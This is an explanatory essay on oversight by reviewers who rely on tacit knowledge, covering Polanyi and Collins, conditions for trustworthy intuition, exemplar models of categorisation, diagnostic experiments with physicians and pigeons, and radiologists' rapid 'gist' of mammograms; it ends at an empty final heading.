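# Human oversight that rests on tacit knowledge

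## What tacit knowledge is and when oversight depends on it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully state, such as how to balance on a bicycle or recognise a friend's face in a crowd. Much oversight depends on reviewers, who judge whether an item (an image, a post, a transaction, the output of an AI system) is acceptable. Some good reviewers rely on tacit knowledge and cannot say what they base their judgments on.

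*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts 1993 research on nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first could not explain.

Explicit criteria are written conditions that someone without the reviewer's experience could apply to reach the same verdict. Oversight of this sort depends on tacit knowledge to the extent that such criteria fall short. A crude test is to give the written criteria to a careful newcomer and compare the newcomer's verdicts with the reviewer's. If they agree, the organisation can lose the reviewer and keep the oversight. If the newcomer approves items that the reviewer would have stopped, and the reviewer turns out to be right about them, then the reviewer has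 knowledge that the written criteria leave out.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is more precise. It distinguishes attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on the eyes, lips and chin, so they can say whose face it is but only vaguely which features they recognised it by. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but Polanyi noted that the result was only one clue among others.

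He thought that the two sorts of awareness exclude each other. When someone turns full attention to the parts of a skill, their performance breaks down, much as the word "table" loses its meaning for someone who repeats it twenty times while listening to the sound. If he is right, a reviewer who has to tick off features while judging may judge worse than one who fills in the form afterwards.

Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded it. So a reviewer can reach a sound verdict and sincerely give a false reason for it.

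Polanyi accepted that tacit knowledge can be partly analysed. He agreed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this can help in training. But he argued that people had the skill before anyone studied it, and that instructions always leave a gap the learner has to close. Medical students, for example, read the symptoms of each disease in a textbook, but the list is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

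### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Polanyi's examples have little in common except that the person who knows something does not put it into words. The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what keeps it from becoming explicit: relational, somatic and collective.

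Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that the holder could put into words but has not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviews of his book, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Suppose a fraud reviewer knows that one retailer's terminals always report the wrong country, and so ignores that warning sign for that retailer. A new colleague might keep blocking the retailer's customers because nobody has thought to mention the terminals.

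Somatic tacit knowledge is held in an individual's body and brain. The person can perform a task without being able to describe how, although researchers might in principle work it out. Polanyi's example of medical percussion fits this description. A physician taps the patient's body and judges what lies beneath from the feel and the sound together. A radiologist who notices a faint patch on an image before starting to reason about it is probably another case.

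Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far the finished product may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective. A content moderator deciding whether a joke has turned into a slur faces much the same problem, made harder because the answer may be different next month.

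According to Collins, people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but they won't be able to do the same with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee" (he leaves open that some genius may yet explain the social scientifically). He also stresses that the three usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. This makes a reviewer's judgment harder to document, because a reviewer who says "I just know" could be relying on something nobody has yet put into words, a trained eye or membership of a community.

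### What follows from "I can't explain it"

It is easy to move without argument between three separate claims about a skill: that nobody can put it into words, that nobody can teach it, and that no machine can do it.

The case of the neonatal nurses shows that knowledge people have not managed to state can still be taught. The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of semi-structured interview methods, to take the nurses through specific incidents. They found cues and patterns the nurses were using, some of them new to the nursing and medical literature and a few of them the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for newcomers. The nurses' initial silence therefore had more to do with the question they were asked than with the limits of language. Knowledge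 can also be taught without being put into words, as when Polanyi's diagnosticians learned what no book had told them by practising under a teacher's guidance.

Software can also pass skills from one person to another. The Bulwark's *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace* describes a chat tool that gave workers the strategies of their highly skilled colleagues in real time. The productivity of the lowest-skilled workers rose by 35 percent, while the most skilled gained nothing. This is good evidence that software can pass on the strategies, but weaker evidence that anybody learned them, because the advice arrived during the work.

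The argument that no machine can do a task that depends on tacit knowledge is sound for conventional software, because programmers have to specify every step. If people know more than they can tell, there will be tasks they do without effort but cannot program, such as identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) applied the phrase "Polanyi's paradox" to the constraint that engineers cannot program a computer to simulate a process they do not explicitly understand.

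Autor uses the task of recognising a chair to show how machine learning can work without an explicit rule. An engineer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back. That rule misses the many chairs without arms or a back, but a looser rule would let in tables. In machine learning, engineers instead supply a large set of labelled examples. An algorithm estimates which attributes make the label "chair" more likely, and the resulting model applies those estimates to new objects. A reviewer who cannot state any criteria for their judgements can still supply thousands of labels.

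A model trained on a reviewer's own verdicts learns to imitate the reviewer, blind spots included, whereas one trained on ground truth, meaning correct verdicts established independently of the reviewer, may come to outperform the reviewer. But even imitation can be an improvement. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from the personality-test profiles of 861 patients whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a regression to each clinician's answers to estimate how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, without asking the clinicians to state the weights. On new cases, the regression models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, apparently because the clinicians, unlike the models, were inconsistent.

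Engineers can also use what Autor calls environmental control, changing the surroundings until the task no longer needs the tacit skill. Robots install windshields on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but human technicians replace broken ones. In reviewing, the equivalent would be to replace a free-text letter with a claims form that has fixed fields.

Autor observed that a model trained on examples, like a person with tacit knowledge, cannot "tell" programmers why it does what it does, so a company can automate a judgment and be no closer to knowing the criteria. He also reported that some computer scientists expected machine learning to match or exceed people as data and computing power grew, while others suspected that it would only ever be right on average and would miss the most important exceptions. The second possibility is a serious worry for oversight,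 because exceptions are a large part of what reviewers are there to catch.

In 2014, Autor could still cite the 16,000 processors that Google's researchers had needed to identify pictures of cats. His lecture slides from March 2026, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, use Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to distinguish AI from traditional computing. But some people still infer that AI can't copy a skill because the people who have it can't explain it. In August 2026, MIT's school of humanities, arts and social sciences publicised a Forbes article under the heading *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct*, with Polanyi's paradox as the supporting argument. The executive's instinct may well be hard to copy, but the executive's inability to explain it is poor evidence of that.

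Collective knowledge is the harder obstacle. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained directly on human verdicts with models limited to stated criteria. The directly trained models predicted better, and their lead widened as more people took part in the judgment. That fits Collins's view that groups hold knowledge that is hard to put into words. It fits less well with his view that no machine could take over the baker's final verdict, since a model can evidently learn some of what a group leaves unsaid. But a model trained on a group's past verdicts learns the norms of that time. When the norms change, someone in the group has to supply new verdicts, so a model that does the reviewing still depends on the group.

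### When an unexplained verdict deserves trust

A reviewer who cannot give reasons may be an expert, or may be confident and wrong. Kahneman and Klein tried to work out how to tell the two apart, starting from opposite experiences. Klein had studied fireground commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. They made good decisions this way. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do, but data from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive validity.

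They agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which means stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. These conditions rest on Herbert Simon's model, in which intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue gives access to something in memory, which may be a general pattern or a single case.

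Validity is compatible with considerable uncertainty. Poker qualifies because skilled play improves the odds, even though any given hand may lose. Long-range political forecasting and predicting the price of an individual stock do not qualify. Where cues are weak, formulas tend to do better than people. In a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

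Frequent feedback doesn't help if it is misleading. In the paper's worst example, an early twentieth-century physician seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

The conditions apply to tasks more than to job titles. James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, and poor performance among court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable and much less so on indications of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule, so an organisation has to ask which sorts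 of item it can trust a given reviewer with. Asking the reviewer is not a good way to find out, because correct intuitions feel the same as faulty ones, and confidence often reflects how neatly the information fits together, whatever its quality. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

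Kahneman and Klein say that the valid cues behind skilled intuition must be specifiable at least in principle, even if the person using them has no idea what they are. So where a reviewer's intuition is skilled, a machine could learn to use the same cues, provided they are in its inputs. If the cue is in the infant's appearance and the model is given only the chart, more training will not help.

### Scoring a reviewer who gives no reasons

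A reviewer's verdicts can be right or wrong even when the reviewer gives no reasons for them. Anyone who has the ground truth can therefore score the reviewer directly, using the hit rate (the share of bad items the reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good items the reviewer rejects).

Suppose a reviewer gives each of ten items a different suspicion score from 1 to 10. The five bad items get 10, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and the five good ones get 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1. The two rates depend on which score the reviewer picks as the cutoff.

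| Reject items scoring at least | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The hit rate rises from 60% to 100% only because the reviewer has become stricter, with no gain in skill. We can therefore learn very little about a reviewer's skill from a hit rate without a false-alarm rate.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, does not depend on where the line is drawn. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores above a randomly chosen good one. The five bad and five good items here make 25 pairs. The bad item with a score of 10 is above all five good ones, the 8 and the 7 are each above four, the 5 is above three and the 3 is above two. The bad item therefore scores higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, which gives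 an AUC of 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

When bad items are rare, a reviewer with a respectable AUC can still be wrong about most of the items they reject. At the rates in the strictest row of the table (60% hits, 20% false alarms), a reviewer who sees 1,000 items, of which 10 are bad, correctly rejects 6 and wrongly rejects 198. Calculating all of these figures also requires someone to check whether the items the reviewer approved were actually good. An organisation that investigates only rejected items can count its false alarms, but it doesn't know how many bad items it approved, so it cannot work out a hit rate.

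## How remembered cases can stand in for criteria

A person can sort items consistently without criteria by comparing each new item with particular ones they remember. Psychologists call these remembered items exemplars. According to exemplar theory, much of what people know about a category, such as dogs or pneumonia, consists of the examples they have met. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, describes how people retrieve a similar earlier example rapidly and unconsciously.

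Exemplar theory answers problems with simpler accounts of categories. *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features In A Medical Diagnosis* (Young, 2009) traces the history of those accounts. Psychologists first supposed that a category has a definition, as a triangle does. But everyday categories are hard to define, as Autor's example of the chair showed. People are also slower to agree that an ostrich is a bird than that a robin is, which is odd if both meet the definition. Prototype theory explained this by supposing that people compare a new item with an average or best example of the category. But an average loses the variety of the cases that went into it. Stored exemplars keep that variety, so somebody who once met a very odd failure has a chance of recognising the next one like it.

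### The arithmetic of resemblance

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer put the idea into mathematical form in 1978 with their context model, and Robert Nosofsky extended it in 1986 as the generalized context model. In Nosofsky's version each case is a point in a space whose dimensions are the features of the case. The distance d between two cases is, in the simplest form, the sum of their differences on each feature, with each difference multiplied by a weight for how much attention the person pays to that feature. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

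s = exp(−c·d)

An identical case lies at distance 0 and has a similarity of 1. The constant c sets how quickly similarity fades. The probability that the person calls a new case bad is a ratio:

P(bad) = summed similarity to remembered bad cases ÷ summed similarity to all remembered cases

Suppose c = 1 and a reviewer remembers only three cases, one failure and two acceptable ones. A new case is at distance 0.5 from the failure and distance 2 from each acceptable case. Its similarity to the failure is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and to each acceptable case exp(−2), or about 0.14. The table compares this with a new case at distance 4 from all three remembered cases, and with a reviewer who never saw the failure.

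| Situation | Similarity to the failure | Summed similarity to the acceptable cases | Total similarity | P(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New case close to the failure | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| New case far from all three | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.33 |
| New case close to the failure, but the reviewer never saw the failure | none | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

The reviewer in the first row does well after only one bad experience. It makes them suspicious of anything that closely resembles it, without anyone having to work out what the two cases have in common.

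In the second row, the figure of one third has almost nothing to do with the new case. All three remembered cases are equally far from it, so the figure is just the share of failures among them. The sign of trouble is the drop in the total from 0.88 to about 0.05. A verdict alone doesn't show this, because "probably fine" could rest on fifty close matches or on none. It would therefore make sense to ask reviewers whether they have seen anything like the case before, as well as whether it looks acceptable. Memory of past cases helps least with a new kind of failure, because it is by definition far from the old ones.

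The third row has the same new case as the first but the opposite result. Two reviewers with the same training and equal skill can disagree because one of them happened to be on duty when something went wrong. If that person leaves, the team may stop being suspicious of such cases, even though no written procedure has changed.

P(bad) depends heavily on the constant c. In the first situation, raising c from 1 to 3 increases P(bad) from 0.69 to 0.98, because only the nearest memory still counts. Lowering it to 0.2 reduces P(bad) to 0.40, because distant memories count nearly as much as close ones. Young objects that exemplar theories seldom define what counts as "sufficiently similar", and that the features that matter may change with the task. Nosofsky's model represents these choices with c and the attention weights, but researchers usually estimate both from the judgments they want to explain,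 so it is easier to fit the model to a reviewer's past judgments than to predict new ones.

### Physicians and the earlier patient

Much of the experimental work on physicians comes from McMaster University in Canada. In the usual design, as Norman describes it, participants study some cases and then diagnose new ones, some of which the experimenters have made to resemble the earlier cases.

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which medical residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders. The doctors did better on a case if they had already seen one like it. An earlier case with the same diagnosis helped less if it looked different, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from having the disease's name in mind. The doctors also chose from a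 list that always contained the correct diagnosis, so they did not have to think of it themselves. The effect was still there after a two-week delay, and it did not depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or had to argue for alternatives before choosing. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, another McMaster paper, estimates that resemblance to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology.

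Resemblance to a remembered case can also mislead. In *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) gave 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents a teaching session on electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Each ECG came with a short story about the patient. In the test that followed, some new ECGs came with stories that resembled earlier ones but had a different correct diagnosis. The residents got 46% right when the story was unfamiliar and 23% when it resembled an earlier one. The students were equally accurate either way.

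The stories matched on details with no medical relevance, such as the patient's job. *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning* (Eva, 2004) gives the example of a patient who is a banker. The formula shows how a job could affect the diagnosis. Suppose a banker's ECG lies at distance 1 from each of two remembered tracings with different diagnoses, one of which came from another banker. Each diagnosis gets a probability of 0.5. If the doctor's memory also registers occupation, and this pushes the non-banker's tracing out to distance 2, the probability of the other banker's diagnosis rises to 0.73, even though the new ECG is the same.

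Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) describes research on warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause bleeding. After one of their patients on warfarin had a severe bleed, physicians were about 20% less likely to prescribe it to others with the condition for at least a year. They already knew that the drug could cause bleeding, and one patient's bleed is weak evidence of the next patient's risk, so the bleed had mainly changed which case came to mind.

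Experts' errors also suggest that they rely on remembered cases. In dermatology, Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that typical slides made up a constant share of errors at all the higher levels of expertise, and that experts still missed some slides that residents found fairly easy. If expertise meant mastering increasingly complex rules, experts should stop missing typical slides and make mistakes mainly on unusual ones. The researchers thought that confusion with similar earlier examples explained the errors better than gaps in the rules did.

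### Rules also need examples

People who apply written criteria still need remembered cases. Polanyi's medical students could not use a textbook's list of symptoms until they had practised at the bedside, and Young suggests that practice supplies examples of the different ways one symptom can appear. In her experiments, novices learned simplified rules for psychiatric diagnoses from written examples and then judged cases whose symptoms supported two diagnoses equally. They leaned towards the diagnosis whose symptoms appeared in familiar wording, and still did so a day later. Familiar but irrelevant details about who the patient was also swayed them. Earlier, Allen, Brooks and colleagues found that the particular examples used to teach diagnostic rules in dermatology substantially biased accuracy (*Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, 1988).

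Two people who learn the same rulebook from different examples may apply it differently. An organisation that gives newcomers written criteria and a few examples is also teaching them to judge by those examples, whether or not it intends to.

Eva reports an experiment in which psychology undergraduates with no medical training learned to diagnose ECGs. One group was told to trust feelings of similarity, another to consider the specific features on the tracing, and a third to do both. The third group was the most accurate, and the other two did about equally well. The students who worked from features alone seemed overwhelmed by them. This bears on Polanyi's worry that attention to the parts of a skill disrupts it. For beginners, at least, checking features helped if they could also go by the overall resemblance. In other research that Eva describes, listing the evidence in a case removed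 the bias that a suggested diagnosis had caused, but only if people made the list close to the time of their judgment. A form that the reviewer fills in much later might not remove the bias.

### How far to trust the experiments

This is weak evidence for a general theory of expert judgment. Caddick and colleagues, who grade evidence from 1 (strongest) to 6, give the Brooks and Hatala papers a 4, the grade for a single original experiment. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman tested only 12 medical students when they compared reasoning by similarity with reasoning by rules. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007) drew mainly on their own research programme when they reviewed the field in *Non-analytical models of clinical reasoning*.

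Norman also worked on a later study that did not find the effect, *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited about a hundred medical students, emergency medicine residents and senior emergency physicians. Participants first checked the diagnoses in a set of written cases. They then diagnosed new cases that fitted two diseases equally well, such as pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Some of the new patients shared personal characteristics with an earlier one. If specific resemblance mattered, participants should have leaned towards the earlier patient's disease, but they did not do so at any level of experience.

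Earlier exposure helped the students name one of the two plausible diseases. They did so 73% of the time without a related earlier case and between 84% and 94% of the time with one, but it made no difference whether the patients were alike. The earlier case seems to have reminded them of the disease in general, an effect that Brooks and colleagues had ruled out for skin disorders. The residents and senior physicians named one of the two diseases 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. They had more room to improve in choosing between the two diseases, but resemblance had no effect there either.

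Resemblance may count for more when doctors look at skin than when they read a description, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Young's novices responded to familiar details in written cases. Monteiro and colleagues point out that the earlier studies were not designed to test how the effect changes with expertise, so it would be rash to conclude from Hatala's residents that experience makes people easier to mislead.

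*A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* (Yoon, Boutis and colleagues, 2020) found evidence against the idea that beginners follow rules and experts match cases. Seven medical students and four more experienced readers (three senior radiology residents and one fully qualified radiologist) talked through X-rays of children's elbows, giving 191 readings in all. The experts stated a rule in 47% of their readings and the students in 14%, while the students mentioned an earlier case in 20% and the experts in 7%. The experts were also more accurate when they used a rule, with an estimated 83% correct against 63% without one, so they do not seem to have used rules just to justify a verdict they had already reached.

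The experts may still have relied on past cases, matching each image against years of experience without noticing. Most of the students' comparisons were with X-rays from the same session, which they could easily recall. In 43% of their readings, more than twice the students' rate, the experts named the key finding immediately and didn't describe how they reached it. Thinking aloud cannot reveal what happened in those moments. The percentages are also rough, because there were only four experts and one person coded all the transcripts.

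Memory tests have not settled how much experts rely on remembered cases. Norman reports that chess experts can look at a mid-game position for five seconds and put about 80% of the pieces back correctly, but most attempts to find a similar advantage among medical experts failed. Physicians may well use past patients without being able to recite their details. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, think it likely that several kinds of knowledge coexist in a physician's memory, including prototypes, individual patients and story-like "scripts" of how a disease unfolds. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Remembered cases can partly replace criteria, to a degree that varies with the task and the person.

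### What pigeons learned from food and pictures

Human experts have also learned from lectures and textbooks, so it is hard to tell how far examples alone would have taken them. Experiments with pigeons avoid this problem. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, taught pigeons to sort medical images using only food rewards. A hungry bird pecked at an image on a touchscreen and then at one of two coloured buttons, one for benign and one for malignant. A correct choice produced a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the bird got no food and the same image reappeared until it chose correctly.

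Four pigeons began with microscope slides of breast tissue, 12 benign and 12 malignant, and did 144 trials a day. Their accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 85% in 15 days. This result alone proves little, because pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures and could have memorized the answer to each of the 24 slides.

The researchers had kept back another 24 slides for this reason. They mixed these with the familiar ones and gave food for either answer on the new slides, so the birds could not learn the answers during the test. The birds got 87% of the familiar slides right and 85% of the new ones. Some birds trained on one set and took the test on the other, and the rest did the reverse, so an easy set of test slides could not explain the result.

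Malignant samples tended to be darker, so the researchers checked whether the birds were relying only on that by training four others on single-colour images with the brightness evened out. These birds reached the same 85% in training, but got only about 70% of new images right. Colour and brightness had evidently helped, but the birds could still do the task without them.

Another four birds then learned to spot microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, on breast X-rays (mammograms). They were right on 84% of familiar images and 72% of new ones, a weaker result than with the tissue slides but still better than guessing.

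The pigeons' last task was to tell malignant breast masses from benign ones, which is also hard for people. A panel of radiologists got about 80% right on the same images. After 80 days of training, two of the birds had reached about 80% on the training images and the other two about 60%. On new images the birds averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four, while still getting 74% of the familiar ones right. Levenson and colleagues concluded that the birds had memorised the pictures. Someone who saw only the training scores would have thought that two of the pigeons could read breast masses as well as radiologists do.

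### Separating memorizing from generalizing

Exemplar theory can account for both outcomes. Suppose a bird has stored 10 malignant and 10 benign masses, with c = 1, and that on the features it notices, every mass is at distance 3 from every other. When a malignant training image is shown again, its stored copy is at distance 0 and contributes a similarity of 1, which raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.74. A new malignant mass is equally far from all 20 memories, so the probability is 0.5. (The distance of 3 is arbitrary, and a larger one would raise the score on familiar images without changing the score on new ones.) Stored cases help with new ones only if cases of the same kind are closer together than cases of different kinds, as they evidently were with the tissue slides. Even then, the slides the birds kept getting wrong resembled the other category, such as a benign sample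 with unusually dense cells.

We therefore cannot tell from a reviewer's score on familiar cases whether they have learned anything they can use on the next case. Testers can find out by setting some cases aside before training, giving no feedback on them during the test, and reporting the scores on familiar and new cases separately. This applies equally to pigeons, trainee moderators, and models trained on an expert's verdicts. The test cases have to be really new. Levenson and colleagues also showed the birds rotated and mirrored copies of the training slides, which was useful practice, but a good score on those would not have shown that the birds could judge another patient's tissue.

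Pooling several reviewers' verdicts does not replace this test. The researchers scored each single-colour tissue image by how many of four birds called it malignant. This score had an AUC of 0.99, while the individual birds' AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The birds evidently made different mistakes, which pooling cancelled out. But they had already trained on all the images, so the 0.99 describes their performance on familiar images.

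Even a good score on unseen cases applies only to cases of roughly the same sort. The new tissue slides came from the same hospital as the old ones, and the researchers had chosen fairly clear examples for both sets. When they compressed the single-colour images to 4% of their original file size, the images showed the same tissue but looked less like those the birds remembered, and accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. The birds needed further training with feedback to get back up to 90%.

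To test how a reviewer would handle a new kind of failure, a tester has to hold back all cases of one kind, not just a random selection of cases. For a fraud team, that would mean removing every example of one scheme from a newcomer's training and seeing whether the newcomer stops it.

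## Radiologists who sense cancer in half a second

Radiologists often report a gut feeling that something is wrong with an image before they can point to anything in it. Psychologists have tested this feeling by showing radiologists images too briefly for them to search. In 1975, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine flashed chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, and radiologists detected abnormalities with 70% accuracy. Most later experiments have used mammograms. Researchers call this rapid overall impression the "gist" of an image. People also form one when they see any familiar kind of scene, such as a beach or a kitchen.

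Some of the experiments include mammograms with no visible lesion (an abnormal area such as a mass). Radiologists still do better than chance on these, although nobody can say what they are responding to.

### Cancer in the opposite breast

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*. A cross appears in the centre of the screen for half a second, then a mammogram for half a second, and then a plain white shape with the same outline as the breast. The white shape stops the visual system from processing the image further. The radiologist then rates the mammogram from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal), with no time limit and no feedback.

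*Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) reviews two of the best-known experiments of this sort, both by Karla Evans and colleagues. Evans's team measured skill with d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number. A d′ of 0 means the radiologist is guessing. A radiologist who flags 69% of the abnormal images and 31% of the normal ones as abnormal has a d′ of about 1. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76 if the ratings for normal and abnormal images follow bell curves of equal width.

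In the first experiment, from 2013, radiologists saw images of both breasts at once, and some of the images showed subtle masses or distorted tissue. Their d′ was about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after two seconds, while people without medical training did no better than chance. The radiologists also had to click on a blank outline to show where the abnormality was. After a half-second view, their clicks were no more accurate than chance.

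The second experiment, from 2016, used 120 images of single breasts. Some contained a lesion and some came from healthy women. The other 40 showed a normal-looking breast from a woman with cancer in the opposite one. Radiologists had a d′ of 1.16 for the images with lesions and 0.59 for the opposite breasts, or AUCs of roughly 0.79 and 0.66. They saw only one breast, so they can't have relied on a difference between left and right.

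### Mammograms from before the cancer was visible

Brennan and colleagues asked whether radiologists could also pick out women who did not yet have a visible cancer. They showed each of 23 specialists in reading mammograms 200 single-breast images, 40 of each of five kinds. The normal images came from women who were still free of cancer two years later. The table shows how well the readers separated each of the other four kinds from the normal images.

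| Kind of image | Lowest AUC | Median AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Normal-looking breast opposite a cancer | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with no visible signs | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The last row has the most remarkable result, but the effect is small. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, so luck is unlikely to explain the group's result, though it could easily explain any one reader's.

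A few odd images do not seem to account for the result either. When Brennan and colleagues removed the two highest-scoring images from the last group, the readers still performed above chance. The average ratings of the two best readers reached an AUC of 0.71, but the researchers picked those two after seeing everyone's scores, which biases the figure upward.

Brennan and colleagues also cite some evidence from ordinary screening, in research on women who had been called back because radiologists felt something was wrong but could not say where. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who were not called back.

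### Why a checklist of lesions would miss it

A checklist of lesions includes masses, calcium deposits and distorted tissue, among others. Radiologists who examined the 40 images in the last row of the table at leisure found none of these. A newcomer who applied the checklist perfectly would therefore call all 40 normal, along with the 40 images that were normal, and would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Adding more kinds of lesion to the list wouldn't help, because the images show nothing for the newcomer to mark.

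"No visible signs" is a radiologist's judgment, so a few of these images may contain a faint lesion that everyone overlooked. If readers had glimpsed such lesions by luck, their ratings should have been higher where the lesion was large or near the centre of the screen. Brennan and colleagues found no such pattern. This is only moderately reassuring, because they tested it on the ratings of just two readers and on 40 images of each kind.

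The signal might still be described in another way, since it probably lies in the fine texture of the whole breast, which a computer can measure. Breast density, the proportion of the breast that is not fat, is already used by doctors as a risk factor, but it did not differ significantly between the normal images and the others. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) reviews work in which Evans and colleagues filtered the mammograms. Removing the fine detail cut d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing the coarse structure left it at 0.96. Radiologists could also detect abnormality, with a d′ of about 0.4, from patches of tissue that did not include the lesion. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that texture measurements predict radiologists' first impressions.

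### Whether radiologists know where the lesion is

Kundel and Nodine thought that radiologists learn from the first glance roughly where to look next. Evans and colleagues proposed instead that radiologists learn only that something is wrong, which prompts a more thorough search. Their main evidence was that radiologists who detected an abnormality could not locate it.

Carrigan and colleagues tested this with 12 readers who had an average of 22 years' experience. The readers saw 160 single-breast images, half of them with one mass, for either 250 milliseconds or one second. They said whether there was a mass and then clicked on its position. A random click would have hit the mass 4.4% of the time. After 250 milliseconds, readers who had correctly reported a mass hit it 35% of the time in fatty breasts, where masses stand out, and 11% of the time in dense breasts, where they are hard to see.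 Many of the misses were close. When clicks within a margin around the mass also counted as hits, accuracy in dense breasts rose to 20%, against 9% for random clicks.

They also pointed out that some apparent cases of detecting a mass without locating it must be lucky guesses. Suppose a reader sees 20 images with a mass and finds 8 of them. If the reader guesses "mass" on a quarter of the images where they see nothing, they will be right about 3 of the other 12, but will almost always click in the wrong place. The reader will seem to have sensed those 3 cancers without locating them, when in fact they sensed nothing. In dense breasts, the number of such cases was no higher than guessing would produce.

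A later experiment supports the idea that a glimpse gives some information about location. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* (2019), Carrigan, Curby and colleagues showed people chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, then asked them to press a key when a grey dot appeared. Radiologists responded faster when the dot was on the same side as a nodule, even though the nodule had nothing to do with the task.

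This weakens the claim that the first impression never includes a location. Carrigan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain the results for opposite breasts and early images, because those images have no mass to locate. The most likely explanation is that radiologists pick up two signals: a rough location when there is a distinct lesion, and a weaker impression of the tissue as a whole.

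### How far to trust a first impression

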